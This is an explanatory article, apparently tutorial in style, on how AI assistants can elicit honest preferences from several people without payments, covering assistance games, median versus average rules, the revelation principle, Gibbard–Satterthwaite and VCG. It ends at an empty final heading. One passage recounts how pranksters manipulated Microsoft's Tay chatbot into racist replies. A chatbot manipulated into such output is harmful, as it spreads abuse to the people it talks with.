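# Eliciting honest preferences for AI assistants without payments

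## Why would anyone misreport preferences to an assistant that is trying to help?

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want so that someone else can act on it. An AI assistant does this when it schedules a team meeting, divides a budget or sets the temperature in a shared office, and a company does it when it trains a model on thousands of people's ratings. The people who supply the information usually have a stake in the decision, and some of them may get a better result by misreporting what they want. Economists study this problem in mechanism design, the theory of choosing rules that lead to good results even when everyone who follows them is self-interested. Their best-known remedy is to charge people for the effect of their answers on everyone else, so that they gain nothing by lying. An assistant can rarely charge people, so it needs another way to get honest answers.

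A principal is a person the assistant acts for. A misreport is a report or action that exaggerates or disguises a principal's preferences.

### One person, one assistant

With a single principal, there is no temptation to misreport. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the model that most later work calls an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment. The human knows a parameter θ, which describes what the human cares about, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and observe each other's action. They receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

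Because the person and the robot share a reward, any signal that gets the person a better result benefits the robot equally, so the person has no reason to mislead it. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the game specifies neither aim.

A person may act against their immediate preference to teach a robot what they want. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items by hand (two paperclips, two staples or one of each) while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. If only the handmade items mattered, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumed the person was choosing this way would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9,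 when 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. This differs from the person's natural choice, but it doesn't mislead the robot, which ends up with a better estimate of θ.

The one-person game is still hard. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* that the two players start without a common language and must build one while every action also earns or loses reward. Their algorithms guarantee, over a long run, about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint plan would earn. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most theorists think is false. Practice looks more encouraging. In *AssistanceZero*,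 Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on an assistance game set in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible building goals, and it significantly cut the number of actions real players took to finish their houses. In both papers, the obstacles are understanding and computation, since neither player gains by lying.

### Three people and a thermostat

Assistants now also work for groups. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the job as choosing the action that maximizes a weighted sum of the users' utilities, within rules about authority and privacy. In the paper's tests of 26 models, the tasks specified the utilities and weights, but an assistant in an office has to learn the utilities from the users. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model with no explicit rule for settling conflicts may favor assertive wording, which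 would give users a reason to overstate their preferences.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this as a game in which each person has a private reward function and maximizes only that. The assistant maximizes some aggregate of these functions, such as the sum or the payoff of the worst-off person. Its goal therefore no longer matches any one person's, and the game stops being fully cooperative. If everyone wants the same thing, or cares about the others' payoffs as much as their own, the game reduces to the one-person case, however many people there are.

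Suppose an assistant can set a thermostat anywhere from 10 to 30 degrees. Ana wants 18, Ben wants 20 and Carla wants 25, and each is less comfortable the further the setting is from their ideal. The assistant asks all three and uses the average. If they answer honestly, it sets the thermostat to 21, which is 4 degrees too cold for Carla. If Carla says 30 instead, the average rises to 22.67, which is only 2.33 degrees too cold for her.

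Ana and Ben can each gain by misreporting too, as long as the other two stay honest. Ana can say 10 and bring the average down to 18.33, almost exactly the temperature Ana wants. Even Ben, whose preference is in the middle, can say 17 and get exactly 20, the temperature Ben wants.

Now suppose the assistant takes the median, the middle of the three reports. Honest answers give 20. If Carla, who wants 25, says 30, the result is still 20. She can change it only by reporting a number below 20, which would move the median further from what she wants.

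The terms of mechanism design apply directly to this example. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns people's reports or actions into a decision, such as "take the average" or "take the median". A person's *type* is their private preferences. Here an ideal temperature is enough to describe it, if discomfort is the distance in degrees from that ideal. The University of Edinburgh's lecture *(Approximate) Mechanism Design on Restricted Domains* (2026) also uses a thermostat and the same distance measure.

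*Social welfare* is the sum or average of everyone's utility. The table gives total discomfort, so lower is better. The last column squares each distance before adding, to represent people who mind one large miss more than several small ones.

| Rule and reports | Setting | Ana's distance | Ben's distance | Carla's distance | Total | Total of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all honest | 21 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 26 |
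| Average, Carla says 30 | 22.67 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 9.67 | 34.3 |
| Median, all honest | 20 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 29 |

Carla's misreport moves the setting 1.67 degrees closer to her preference and a combined 3.33 degrees further from Ana's and Ben's. The last column shows why a well-meaning assistant might average the reports. When discomfort is measured as the squared distance from each person's preference, the average of honest reports gives the lowest total. Using the median instead raises that total slightly, from 26 to 29, but removes the gain from lying, which would have raised it by more.

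A *dominant strategy* is a way of reporting that serves a person at least as well as any other, whatever the others report. Under the median, honesty is a dominant strategy for all three people. Under the average, Carla has no dominant strategy. Carla's best report is 30 if Ana and Ben are honest, but if they both said 30, Carla would have to say 15 to bring the average back to 25.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of reports from which nobody can gain by changing their own report alone. Under the average, the only equilibrium is for Ana to report 10, Ben 20 and Carla 30. Ben's report is honest only because 20 happens to be the middle of the dial. Rollmann's *Voting over Resource Allocation* gives an example without this coincidence. Three members of a volleyball team split 100 euros between balls and jerseys, and they want 25, 40 and 65 euros to go on balls. In the equilibrium under the average,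 they vote 0, 20 and 100, so the middle member must also misreport to get 40.

The equilibrium average in the office is 20, the same as the median. Exaggerations cancel out like this only if everyone exaggerates and can guess what the others will say. If only Carla works out the trick, the office is set to 22.67. Even when the exaggerations cancel out, the assistant is left with a false record that Ana likes 10 degrees, which will matter on the first day Ana is in the office alone. Puppe and Rollmann (2021) studied this kind of exaggeration in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, a laboratory experiment in which groups of five divided a budget among three projects. When the votes were averaged, people voted for extremes largely as theory predicts if the best strategy was easy to identify, and less often if it was not.

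A mechanism is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. If f is the rule, t a person's true type, r any other report, x the others' reports and u the person's utility, strategyproofness requires u(f(t, x)) ≥ u(f(r, x)) for every person and every t, r and x. The median is strategyproof, but the average is not. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for model training, along with a looser one that subtracts a small ε from the right-hand side. Mechanisms that meet the looser condition are *approximately strategyproof*, meaning that a person can gain at most ε by misreporting. The average gets closer to being strategyproof as the group grows, because one report can shift it by at most 20/n degrees when n people share the dial. That is 6.67 degrees for three people and 0.1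 degrees for two hundred.

Strategyproofness is a demanding standard, and it is easy to confuse with a weaker one, under which honesty is each person's best choice only if the others are honest too. Suppose the three ideals had been 10, 20 and 30 and the assistant averaged the answers. Honest answers would give 20, and nobody could get a better result by changing only their own answer, so honesty would be a Nash equilibrium. But if Ana said 16, out of politeness or by mistake, Ben's best answer would become 14. Ben would therefore have to trust the others to be honest or correctly predict their answers, whereas under a strategyproof rule he would not need to think about them.

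Honesty is a dominant strategy under the median, so no one can do better by lying, whatever the others report, but people may still misreport. If Ana, Ben and Carla all say 10, the result is 10, and none of them can change it alone. This is also a Nash equilibrium, even though all three would be better off if they all told the truth.

### Three ways of learning what people want

So far the assistant has only asked people what they prefer. Assistants also learn through two other channels, and people have an incentive to misreport in all three.

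People can also misreport their preferences when they label or compare outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labelers compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs, to those choices. The developers then train the original model to produce outputs that score highly. A labeler who wants the finished model to lean a certain way can mark the answer that leans that way as better even when it is worse, much as Carla might claim to prefer 29 degrees to 26. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that labelers may systematically misreport in this way to reinforce narratives they favor.

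The remaining channel is observed behavior, from which the assistant infers what people want, as the robot did with the paperclips. The actions it observes, called demonstrations, are sometimes harder to fake than words. Carla can turn the dial to 30 every morning, but then she has to sit in the heat, and some mechanisms for several principals make use of such discomfort. When an action has no downside for the person taking it, it is as easy to fake as words. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from the people who wrote to it. Within 24 hours, pranksters had it mixing racist remarks into its replies. Their messages were extreme, like Carla's 30, but they also sent a great many of them, so Tay is only weak evidence that exaggeration alone can sway an assistant.

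### Misreports, mistakes and missing preferences

A labeler can give a false answer without being strategic, because even honest labels are noisy. In the standard statistical model of comparisons, a labeler prefers output A to output B with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the values the labeler places on the two. If A is better by one unit, an honest labeler picks it about 73% of the time and picks B in error the other 27%. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish these errors from misreports, in which the labeler answers, with the same noise, as though they held different values.

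People may also have no settled preference to report. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6%, not far above chance, when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, but nobody in it had any evident reason to deceive.

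*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts such cases by cause. Some annotators have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, and would form a different one if the wording changed. Sometimes the measurement fails. The first problem calls for dropping or downweighting answers that reflect no preference, the second for redesigning the question, and the third for repairing the instrument. Better incentives would do little to fix any of these problems, since a person with no view about two answers has no preference to report honestly.

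Asking the same question twice exposes people who have no settled view, but it would not expose Carla, because she would say 30 both times.

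## What do the revelation principle and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem establish?

Carla says 30 because the assistant averages the reports, so the obvious remedy is to change the procedure. The assistant could hold several rounds of voting, let people veto settings, score proposals by a new formula, or try any of countless other procedures. Two results from the 1970s narrow the search. The revelation principle usually lets a designer who wants a good equilibrium consider only *direct mechanisms*, which ask people to state their preferences, and only those that give people no reason to lie. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that very few such mechanisms exist when people may have any preferences at all.

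### Why a designer can simply ask

Take any mechanism, however elaborate, in which each person has a dominant strategy. A strategy here is a plan for every type the person might have, such as "if I want 25, I say 30". Write sᵢ(tᵢ) for what person i does when their type is tᵢ, and g for the rule that turns everyone's actions into a result. Now build a direct mechanism that asks for types, works out what each person would have done, and applies the old rule:

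f(t₁, …, tₙ) = g(s₁(t₁), …, sₙ(tₙ))

This new mechanism is strategyproof. Suppose Carla, whose type is t, could do better by claiming to be type r. The mechanism would then play s(r) for her instead of s(t). But she could also have done better by playing s(r) under the old rules, which contradicts the assumption that s(t) was dominant. The mechanism already plays Carla's best strategy, including any exaggeration that would help her. If she lies, it plays the strategy of someone with different preferences.

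The other version of the principle concerns Bayesian equilibrium, in which people know their own type but have only probabilities for everyone else's. Each person's strategy maximizes their expected utility if the others follow theirs. The same construction gives a direct mechanism in which E[u(f(t, x))] ≥ E[u(f(r, x))] for every false report r, where the expectation is over the others' true types x. This is weaker than strategyproofness because honesty is best only on average and only if the others are honest.

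### The direct version of averaging

When the office averages its reports, the equilibrium reports are 10, 20 and 30, which average 20. The assistant could instead ask for true ideals, compute those three reports itself and set the dial to 20.

The proof above does not quite cover this case, because Ben's equilibrium report depends on what the others want. He reports 20 when Carla wants 25, but would report 30 if she wanted 19. So if Carla lied to the direct mechanism, she would change the report it makes for Ben as well as the one it makes for her. In the original game, she could not change Ben's report. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, warns that honesty can fail in such cases and needs a separate proof.

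For averaging, it can be proved that there is only one equilibrium result. In equilibrium, anyone who wants a warmer room than the result must already be reporting 30, and anyone who wants a cooler one must be reporting 10. Suppose there were two equilibrium results. People who want a warmer room than the cooler result already report 30 in that equilibrium, so their reports can't be higher in the warmer one. Everyone else wants a cooler room than the warmer result, so they report 10 in the warmer equilibrium. No one's report is higher in the warmer equilibrium, so the average can't be higher either, which is a contradiction.

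*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) gives a formula for the result, which is the median of the n ideals and n − 1 fixed numbers. For three people on this dial, the fixed numbers are 16.67 and 23.33, the averages when one or two people report 30 and the rest report 10. With ideals of 18, 20 and 25, the result is the median of 16.67, 18, 20, 23.33 and 25, which is 20. Since nobody's report affects the fixed numbers, the direct mechanism is strategyproof for the same reason as the plain median.

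Novikov credits a more general explanation to the Soviet control theorists Burkov and Enaleev. A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when each person faces a menu of results that their own report cannot change, and receives the one they like best. With Ana at 18 and Ben at 20, Carla's menu under the direct mechanism runs from 18 to 20, and an honest report gets her 20, the closest result to the 25 she wants. Under plain averaging, her menu runs from 16 to 22.67, and an honest report gets her 21, even though 22.67 is closer to 25.

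The result need not match the plain median. If the ideals were 11, 12 and 25, the median would be 12, leaving Carla 13 degrees too cold. In the averaging equilibrium, the reports are 10, 10 and 30, which set the dial to 16.67. The direct mechanism reaches the same setting from honest answers. In a later paper, *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (2011), Renault and Trannoy worked out how far the equilibrium can be from the true average in a large population. When the average ideal is in the middle of the scale, the gap is at most about a fifth of the scale, or some 4 degrees on this dial, whereas the median could be anywhere on the scale.

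### What the principle leaves open

A direct mechanism can reproduce the results of other mechanisms but can't add new ones. Suppose the assistant wants the true average of the ideals, which is 21. If any mechanism delivered it in dominant strategies, then asking for ideals and averaging them would be strategyproof, but Carla's 30 is a counterexample. The revelation principle is probably most useful because it lets this one counterexample rule out every mechanism for finding the true average in dominant strategies, including those nobody has invented.

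No mechanism can guarantee the true average in Nash equilibrium either, as Renault and Trannoy note. Suppose Ana wants 18, Ben 20 and Carla 26, and some mechanism has an equilibrium that gives their average, 21.33. Now suppose Carla wants 28 instead. The settings she prefers to 21.33 are still all the warmer ones, so if she could not reach any of them before, she cannot now. The old equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium and still gives 21.33, although the true average is now 22.

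The principle also leaves other equilibria in place, and a direct mechanism can have more of them than the mechanism it replaces. Everyone saying 10 under the median was one example, and Nunez and Xefteris point out in *Implementation via approval mechanisms* that any other shared answer is also an equilibrium. The direct version of averaging has the same problem over a narrower range. If all three people claim to want 23, the result is 23 and nobody can change it alone, whereas the only equilibrium result of averaging itself is 20. Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013) extend this advantage of averaging to a wider family of rules in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*. For an assistant, the direct version still seems better, because its bad equilibria last only while people keep giving reports that never serve them better than honest ones, and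 the averaging game requires everyone to guess what everyone else wants.

Unwanted equilibria are a more serious problem in the Bayesian version, where honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example in which two people each report one of two equally likely types. Both lose a point if exactly one of them lies, and otherwise neither loses anything. Both being honest is an equilibrium, but both lying is also an equilibrium, and the designer likes it less. Whitmeyer adds a third message that is better for the sender than any lie but worse than the truth once nobody lies, so only the honest equilibrium remains. A direct mechanism cannot include the third message because it has exactly as many possible reports as types.

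Whitmeyer proves that designers can always restrict themselves to direct mechanisms only if they judge each mechanism by its best equilibrium, which makes the revelation principle a "principle of optimism". In a common class of settings, well-chosen payments can remove the other equilibria at almost no loss to the designer, but this does little for an assistant that can't charge anyone. The Bayesian version of the principle also assumes that the designer knows what people believe about each other. A direct mechanism built for one set of beliefs may reward lying under another, and an assistant new to a team will rarely know what its members believe about each other.

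People also have to be able to answer the question. An ideal temperature is a single number, but ten holiday plans can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, argues that even software agents trading for people can easily report a few feature weights but not full rankings. Asking for everything at once can also make it harder to see that honesty is safe. A mechanism is called obviously strategyproof if, at any point where a lie would first differ from the honest answer, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good as the best possible result of the lie. *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation* gives examples of rules that meet this standard when people answer a series of questions, but not when they state their whole preference at once.

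Finally, the designer must commit to the rule. Suppose the assistant promises to use the median but, after receiving honest answers, uses their average because it gives a lower total of squared distances. If Carla expects this, she will say 30.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The revelation principle reduces the question to which direct mechanisms are strategyproof. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently found the answer for voting rules that take everyone's ranking of a finite set of options and pick one winner without using chance. If people may submit any ranking and at least three options can win, such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed person always gets their favorite among the options that can win.

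*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from a more general one that covers any procedure, whether people give grades, compare a model's outputs or demonstrate what they want. If at least three results are possible and everyone has a dominant strategy whatever their preferences, one person, a dictator, can force any of the results. The revelation principle links the two theorems. If such a procedure existed without a dictator, a mechanism could play everyone's dominant strategy for them and would then be a strategyproof voting rule without a dictator, which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out.

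A choice of lunch shows how a voting rule can reward misreporting. Ana ranks noodles over pizza over salad, Ben ranks pizza over salad over noodles, and Carla ranks salad over noodles over pizza. Two of the three prefer noodles to pizza, two prefer pizza to salad, and two prefer salad to noodles. Suppose the assistant follows the natural rule of choosing the option that beats each of the others by a majority. No option does so here, so the assistant needs a tiebreak. Whichever option it picks is somebody's last choice, and that person can get their second choice instead by swapping their top two in the ranking they report.

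| Tiebreak picks | Who ranks it last | That person's false ranking | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | Ben | Salad, pizza, noodles | Salad |
| Pizza | Carla | Noodles, salad, pizza | Noodles |
| Salad | Ana | Pizza, noodles, salad | Pizza |

In each row, the new winner beats both rivals by two votes to one, and the person who lied gets their second choice instead of their third. No tiebreak can prevent this. The example covers only rules that follow majority preference, but the theorem extends the conclusion to every rule without a dictator.

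The theorem depends on each of its conditions. With two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, since voting against one's favorite can only help the other option. The thermostat has far more than two settings, yet the median rule is strategyproof without being a dictatorship. This is possible because nobody in the office can rank both 10 and 30 above 20, so the theorem's condition of unrestricted preferences isn't met.

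The theorem guarantees only that someone could gain by lying in at least one situation, not that such situations are common. In the lunch example, they are not especially rare. If each person is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in 18, are cycles like this one. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2018) gives a lower bound on the share of random situations in which someone could gain, for any rule that differs enough from every strategyproof one. The bound falls only polynomially as voters and options are added, so the difficulty of computing a manipulation can't be relied on to prevent it. But for three people and three options, the paper's explicit bound is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰, which is too small to help estimate how often people could actually gain by lying.

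### Adding chance

A lottery might decide instead of a fixed person. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes three strategyproof schemes, which he calls "unattractive". The first draws a ballot at random and follows its first choice. The second draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them, using ballots already cast. The third flips a coin to choose between the first two.

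Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme for rankings without ties is a lottery over *unilateral* and *duple* schemes. A scheme is unilateral if only one person's ballot can affect the result, and duple if the result always comes from one fixed pair of options.

In his proof, Gibbard considers a voter who swaps two neighboring options, x and y, on a ballot. Under a strategyproof scheme, the swap can shift probability only from the option that falls to the one that rises. If it changed any other option's probability, a voter with suitable utilities could gain from a false swap. Gibbard then shows that the amount shifted is the sum of a part that depends only on that voter's ballot and a part that depends only on how all the voters rank x against y. The single-ballot parts add up to unilateral schemes and the pairwise parts to duple ones.

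The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules without chance, follows as a special case. Such a rule gives every option a probability of 0 or 1, and a lottery over schemes can do that only if all the schemes pick the same option for any given set of ballots. The rule must therefore be unilateral or duple. If at least three options can win, it isn't duple, so one voter's ballot decides the outcome. Honesty is always that voter's best strategy only if they always get their favorite of the options that can win.

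If a scheme must also never pick an option that everyone ranks below some other, the duple parts are excluded, since everyone might prefer a third option to both members of the pair. That leaves only random dictatorship, in which a lottery with fixed odds picks whose first choice wins. Random dictatorship can miss an obvious compromise. Suppose Ana values noodles at 1, pizza at 0.9 and salad at 0, while Ben values salad at 1, pizza at 0.9 and noodles at 0. Drawing one of their ballots at even odds gives each an expected value of 0.5, but ordering pizza would give both 0.9. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, only an outright dictatorship is strategyproof and never picks a lottery when everyone prefers another.

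*Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the result beyond rankings to any procedure with finitely many strategies, including those that let people report the strength of their preferences, which rankings leave out.

### Which assumptions can give way

If people can pay, a rule can rely on everyone's preference for keeping more of their own money. Where preferences have a known shape, as on the thermostat, the median is strategyproof without a dictator. A designer willing to give up some social welfare can look for the best strategyproof rule instead of the best rule overall. One who can tolerate small gains from lying can use an approximately strategyproof rule, such as an average over hundreds of people. If the same people face many decisions, a fixed budget of points can ensure that exaggerating today leaves them with less influence later.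 If making a report is itself a burden, as a day at 30 degrees is for Carla, the theorem no longer applies, because it assumes people care only about the final result.

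## Why can payments not solve the problem here?

If people can pay, an assistant can use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism to get honest answers and still choose the option that is worth most to the group. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the mechanism between 1961 and 1973. Each person reports how much money every option is worth to them. The assistant chooses the option with the highest total and charges each person for the loss their presence causes the others.

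### How VCG works

Suppose the assistant has to book one of two restaurants for a team dinner. Restaurant A is worth 6 euros to Ana and nothing to the others. Restaurant B is worth 4 euros to Ben, 3 to Carla and nothing to Ana. B wins by 7 to 6. Without Ben, A would have won by 6 to 3, and the other two would have had 6 euros of value instead of 3. Ben therefore pays the 3 euros they lose. Without Carla, A would have won by 6 to 4, so she pays 2. B would also have won without Ana, so she pays nothing.

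None of them can gain by lying. If Ben claims 10, he still pays 3. If he claims 2, A wins, and he loses a dinner worth 4 that would have cost him 3. Ana can win by claiming 8, but she would then pay 7 for something she values at 6.

Write vⱼ(x) for the value person j reports for option x, and a for the option the assistant chooses. Person i pays

pᵢ = max_b Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(b) − Σ_{j≠i} vⱼ(a)

Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* proves in a few lines that honesty is dominant. Person i ends up with their true value for a, plus everyone else's reported value for a, minus the "max" term. The "max" term depends only on what the others report, so person i cannot change it. The first two terms add up to the group's total value for a, with person i's true value included. If person i reports honestly, the assistant chooses the option that maximizes this total, so no lie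 can do better.

With two options, a majority vote is also strategyproof, and it requires no payments. VCG also accounts for how much people care. If A were worth 10 to Ana, a majority vote would still choose B, but VCG would choose A and charge Ana 7.

Payments can make honesty the best choice even when the office thermostat is set to the average request. Suppose each person loses one cent for every squared degree between the dial and the temperature they want. Without Carla, the dial would be at 19, and Ana and Ben would lose 2 cents between them. If Carla honestly asks for 25, the dial moves to 21 and they lose 10 cents, so she pays the 8-cent difference. If she asks for 30 instead, she pays 26.9 cents. The lie reduces her discomfort by 10.6 cents but raises her payment by 18.9 cents.

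### Obstacles that a better system could remove

Most assistants have no way to bill the people they serve. Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments to labelers "often impractical", and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) points out that settling a payment with a phone user for every query is costly. But the lack of billing looks like little more than a missing feature, since an employer could deduct a few euros from a team's budget and many consumer assistants already charge a subscription.

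False identities are a bigger worry. Sanghvi and Parkes (2004) note in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions* that bidders can manipulate VCG by using several names. Suppose Carla is away, leaving only Ben's 4 euros for B against Ana's 6 for A. Ben opens a second account and claims 7 from each. B wins by 14 to 6, and neither account pays anything, because the other would have won alone. Identity checks would stop this, and an office assistant can identify its users anyway. The median has a similar weakness, since Carla could set the thermostat to 25 by adding two accounts that report 25. False accounts are therefore a reason to check identities under any rule, and a poor argument against payments in particular.

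### Obstacles that would remain

Identity checks don't prevent collusion between real people. If Ben and Carla agree to claim 7 each, B wins and both pay nothing. Even if A were worth 100 to Ana, they could get the same result by claiming 101 each. The median resists collusion better, since no group can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. Collusion is probably reason enough to reject VCG in a small team whose members talk to each other, but a much weaker objection among strangers.

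The 5 euros that Ben and Carla paid also has to leave the group. If the three split it equally, Ana has a reason to lie. By claiming 6.90 instead of 6, she still loses the vote but raises the total collected to 6.80, and her share grows from 1.67 to 2.27. A refund that gives nobody a reason to lie can depend only on the other people's reports. Ben's refund would then have to be the same if he had strongly preferred A. In that case nobody would have owed anything, so there would be no money to refund. The same argument applies to Ana and Carla. The assistant therefore can't refund any of the money here unless it runs a deficit or charges someone extra in other cases.

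In the 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that if people may value the options in any way, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the option with the highest total value, and always have payments that add up to zero. A common response, described by Drexl and Kleiner (2015) in *Optimal Private Good Allocation*, is to return as much of the money as possible without distorting incentives. They question whether the mechanism should always choose the best option, since a rule that sometimes misses it may leave people with more after payments.

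The loss can be large. The dinner is worth 7 euros to the group, but after paying, the group keeps only 2. A coin flip between the restaurants would have given them 6.50 on average, without charging them or asking their preferences. The money isn't wasted if it goes to a charity or back to the employer, so the surplus is a decisive objection to payments only when no outsider is an acceptable recipient. The assistant's own provider would be a bad choice, because it would earn more when its users disagreed.

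VCG can collect too little when the group has a bill to pay. Suppose a shared subscription costs 9 euros and is worth 4 euros to each of three people. Buying it is worthwhile because its total value is 12 euros. But each person pays only 1 euro, the difference between the cost and the 8 euros it is worth to the other two. The payments total 3 euros, so someone outside the group must cover the remaining 6.

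A deeper difficulty is that VCG treats money as a common measure of what people want. Nisan calls this an assumption, though a fairly reasonable one in many circumstances. It seems less reasonable for comfort at work, or for what a model tells people about religion. For the thermostat, the assistant assumed that a squared degree was worth one cent to everyone. If it is worth three cents to Carla, she will lie, because saying 30 saves her 31.7 cents of discomfort and adds only 18.9 cents to her payment.

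The assistant could avoid this by asking everyone to state their discomfort in cents. It would then be safe to answer honestly again, but the answers would reflect wealth as well as need. Suppose a euro matters twice as much to Ana as to Ben or Carla. Measured in their euros, restaurant A is worth 12 to her, against 7 for B, yet under VCG the assistant would still book B. *Knitting and Ironing* (Kang and Zheng, 2019) shows that a designer can use such differences by having people who value money less buy a desirable item and paying people who value money more to take an undesirable one. This solution depends on how these valuations are distributed, which an assistant would have to learn. Equal budgets of points would remove differences in wealth, but people would need a reason to save their points. No billing system can make a euro matter equally to everyone, so payments cannot solve the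 problem wherever incomes differ much and the assistant is supposed to weigh people equally.

People may also object to selling influence at all. *Multi-Parameter Mechanisms for Consumer Surplus Maximization* (2024) notes that monetary payments may be undesirable or even illegal in some settings. Charging colleagues for a choice of restaurant is only awkward, but the objection seems decisive for a model that millions of people consult about politics or medicine, because the payments that keep a group honest also let it buy changes to everyone else's answers.

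### Where payments could work

Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, argues that research which keeps honesty a dominant strategy while compromising on the other practical problems has limited practical value. That is probably too pessimistic, since Facebook has used VCG to sell advertising. But advertisers, unlike people in an office, have budgets and mostly want more money.

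Developers already pay some labelers, but a flat fee gives labelers no incentive to be honest, since they earn it whatever they answer. A developer could instead pay each labeler a fixed fee minus the harm their answers cause the other labelers. The fixed fee doesn't depend on the labeler's own answers, so the proof still holds. If the fee is large enough, no labeler has to pay anything, and the developer keeps whatever it deducts. This removes both the billing problem and the surplus problem.

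*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes charges of this kind. Labelers split 100% between possible answers instead of picking one. In the paper's example of misreporting, one labeler favors the first answer by 60 to 40, while all the others put it at 20 to 80. The rule takes the lowest share anyone gives each answer and rescales these shares to total 100%, which yields about 33 to 67. If the lone labeler claims about 87 to 13, the result becomes the 60 to 40 they wanted. The paper removes this gain by switching to a rule that minimizes the total distance between the labelers' opinions and the result, and charging each labeler for the extra distance they impose on the others.

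The charge is in the same units as the distance, so the proposal needs a known exchange rate between money and disagreement, as the thermostat example did. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most existing RLHF imposes no such charge, and suggest that a government could impose one through taxes or an AI company could do so through negative payments. Their experiments test other parts of the paper, not the charges.

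*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and pays for its influence on the result. Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying. If it sees some value in every possible response but likes some more than others, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favorite. A payment rule based on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism removes this gain. In tests with two groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other funny ones, a group that exaggerated got a model it valued more, but its higher payment left it worse off than if it had been honest.

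The provider has to train another model without a group to find out how much harm that group causes, so ten groups mean ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may produce negative payments. They also assume that groups value the model in money, which is plausible for hospitals sharing a training bill but much less so for individual users.

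In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024), advertisers pay because they want a chatbot's reply to mention their products. Plain VCG would have to find the best of all possible replies, and *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) explains that finding the exact optimum is infeasible in complex problems. With an approximate search, the proof that VCG makes honest reporting optimal no longer holds, because an advertiser's false report might lead the search to a reply that advertiser prefers.

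Soumalias and colleagues get around this by having a model write a limited set of candidate replies. Advertisers score each one, and the system draws a reply at random, favoring those with high total scores and those an ordinary model would be likely to give. The payments are designed for this rule, so honest scoring is each advertiser's best strategy whatever the others do, even with few candidates. In the main experiments, with two advertisers per query, 20 candidates came close to the estimated optimum and used about as much computation as five ordinary queries. An advertiser can still lose by staying out, because the reply may favor its rivals. The user doesn't bid and is protected only by the preference for ordinary replies. The mechanism therefore gets honest reports from advertisers, but not from the users the assistant is meant to serve.

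### Paying with wasted time or effort

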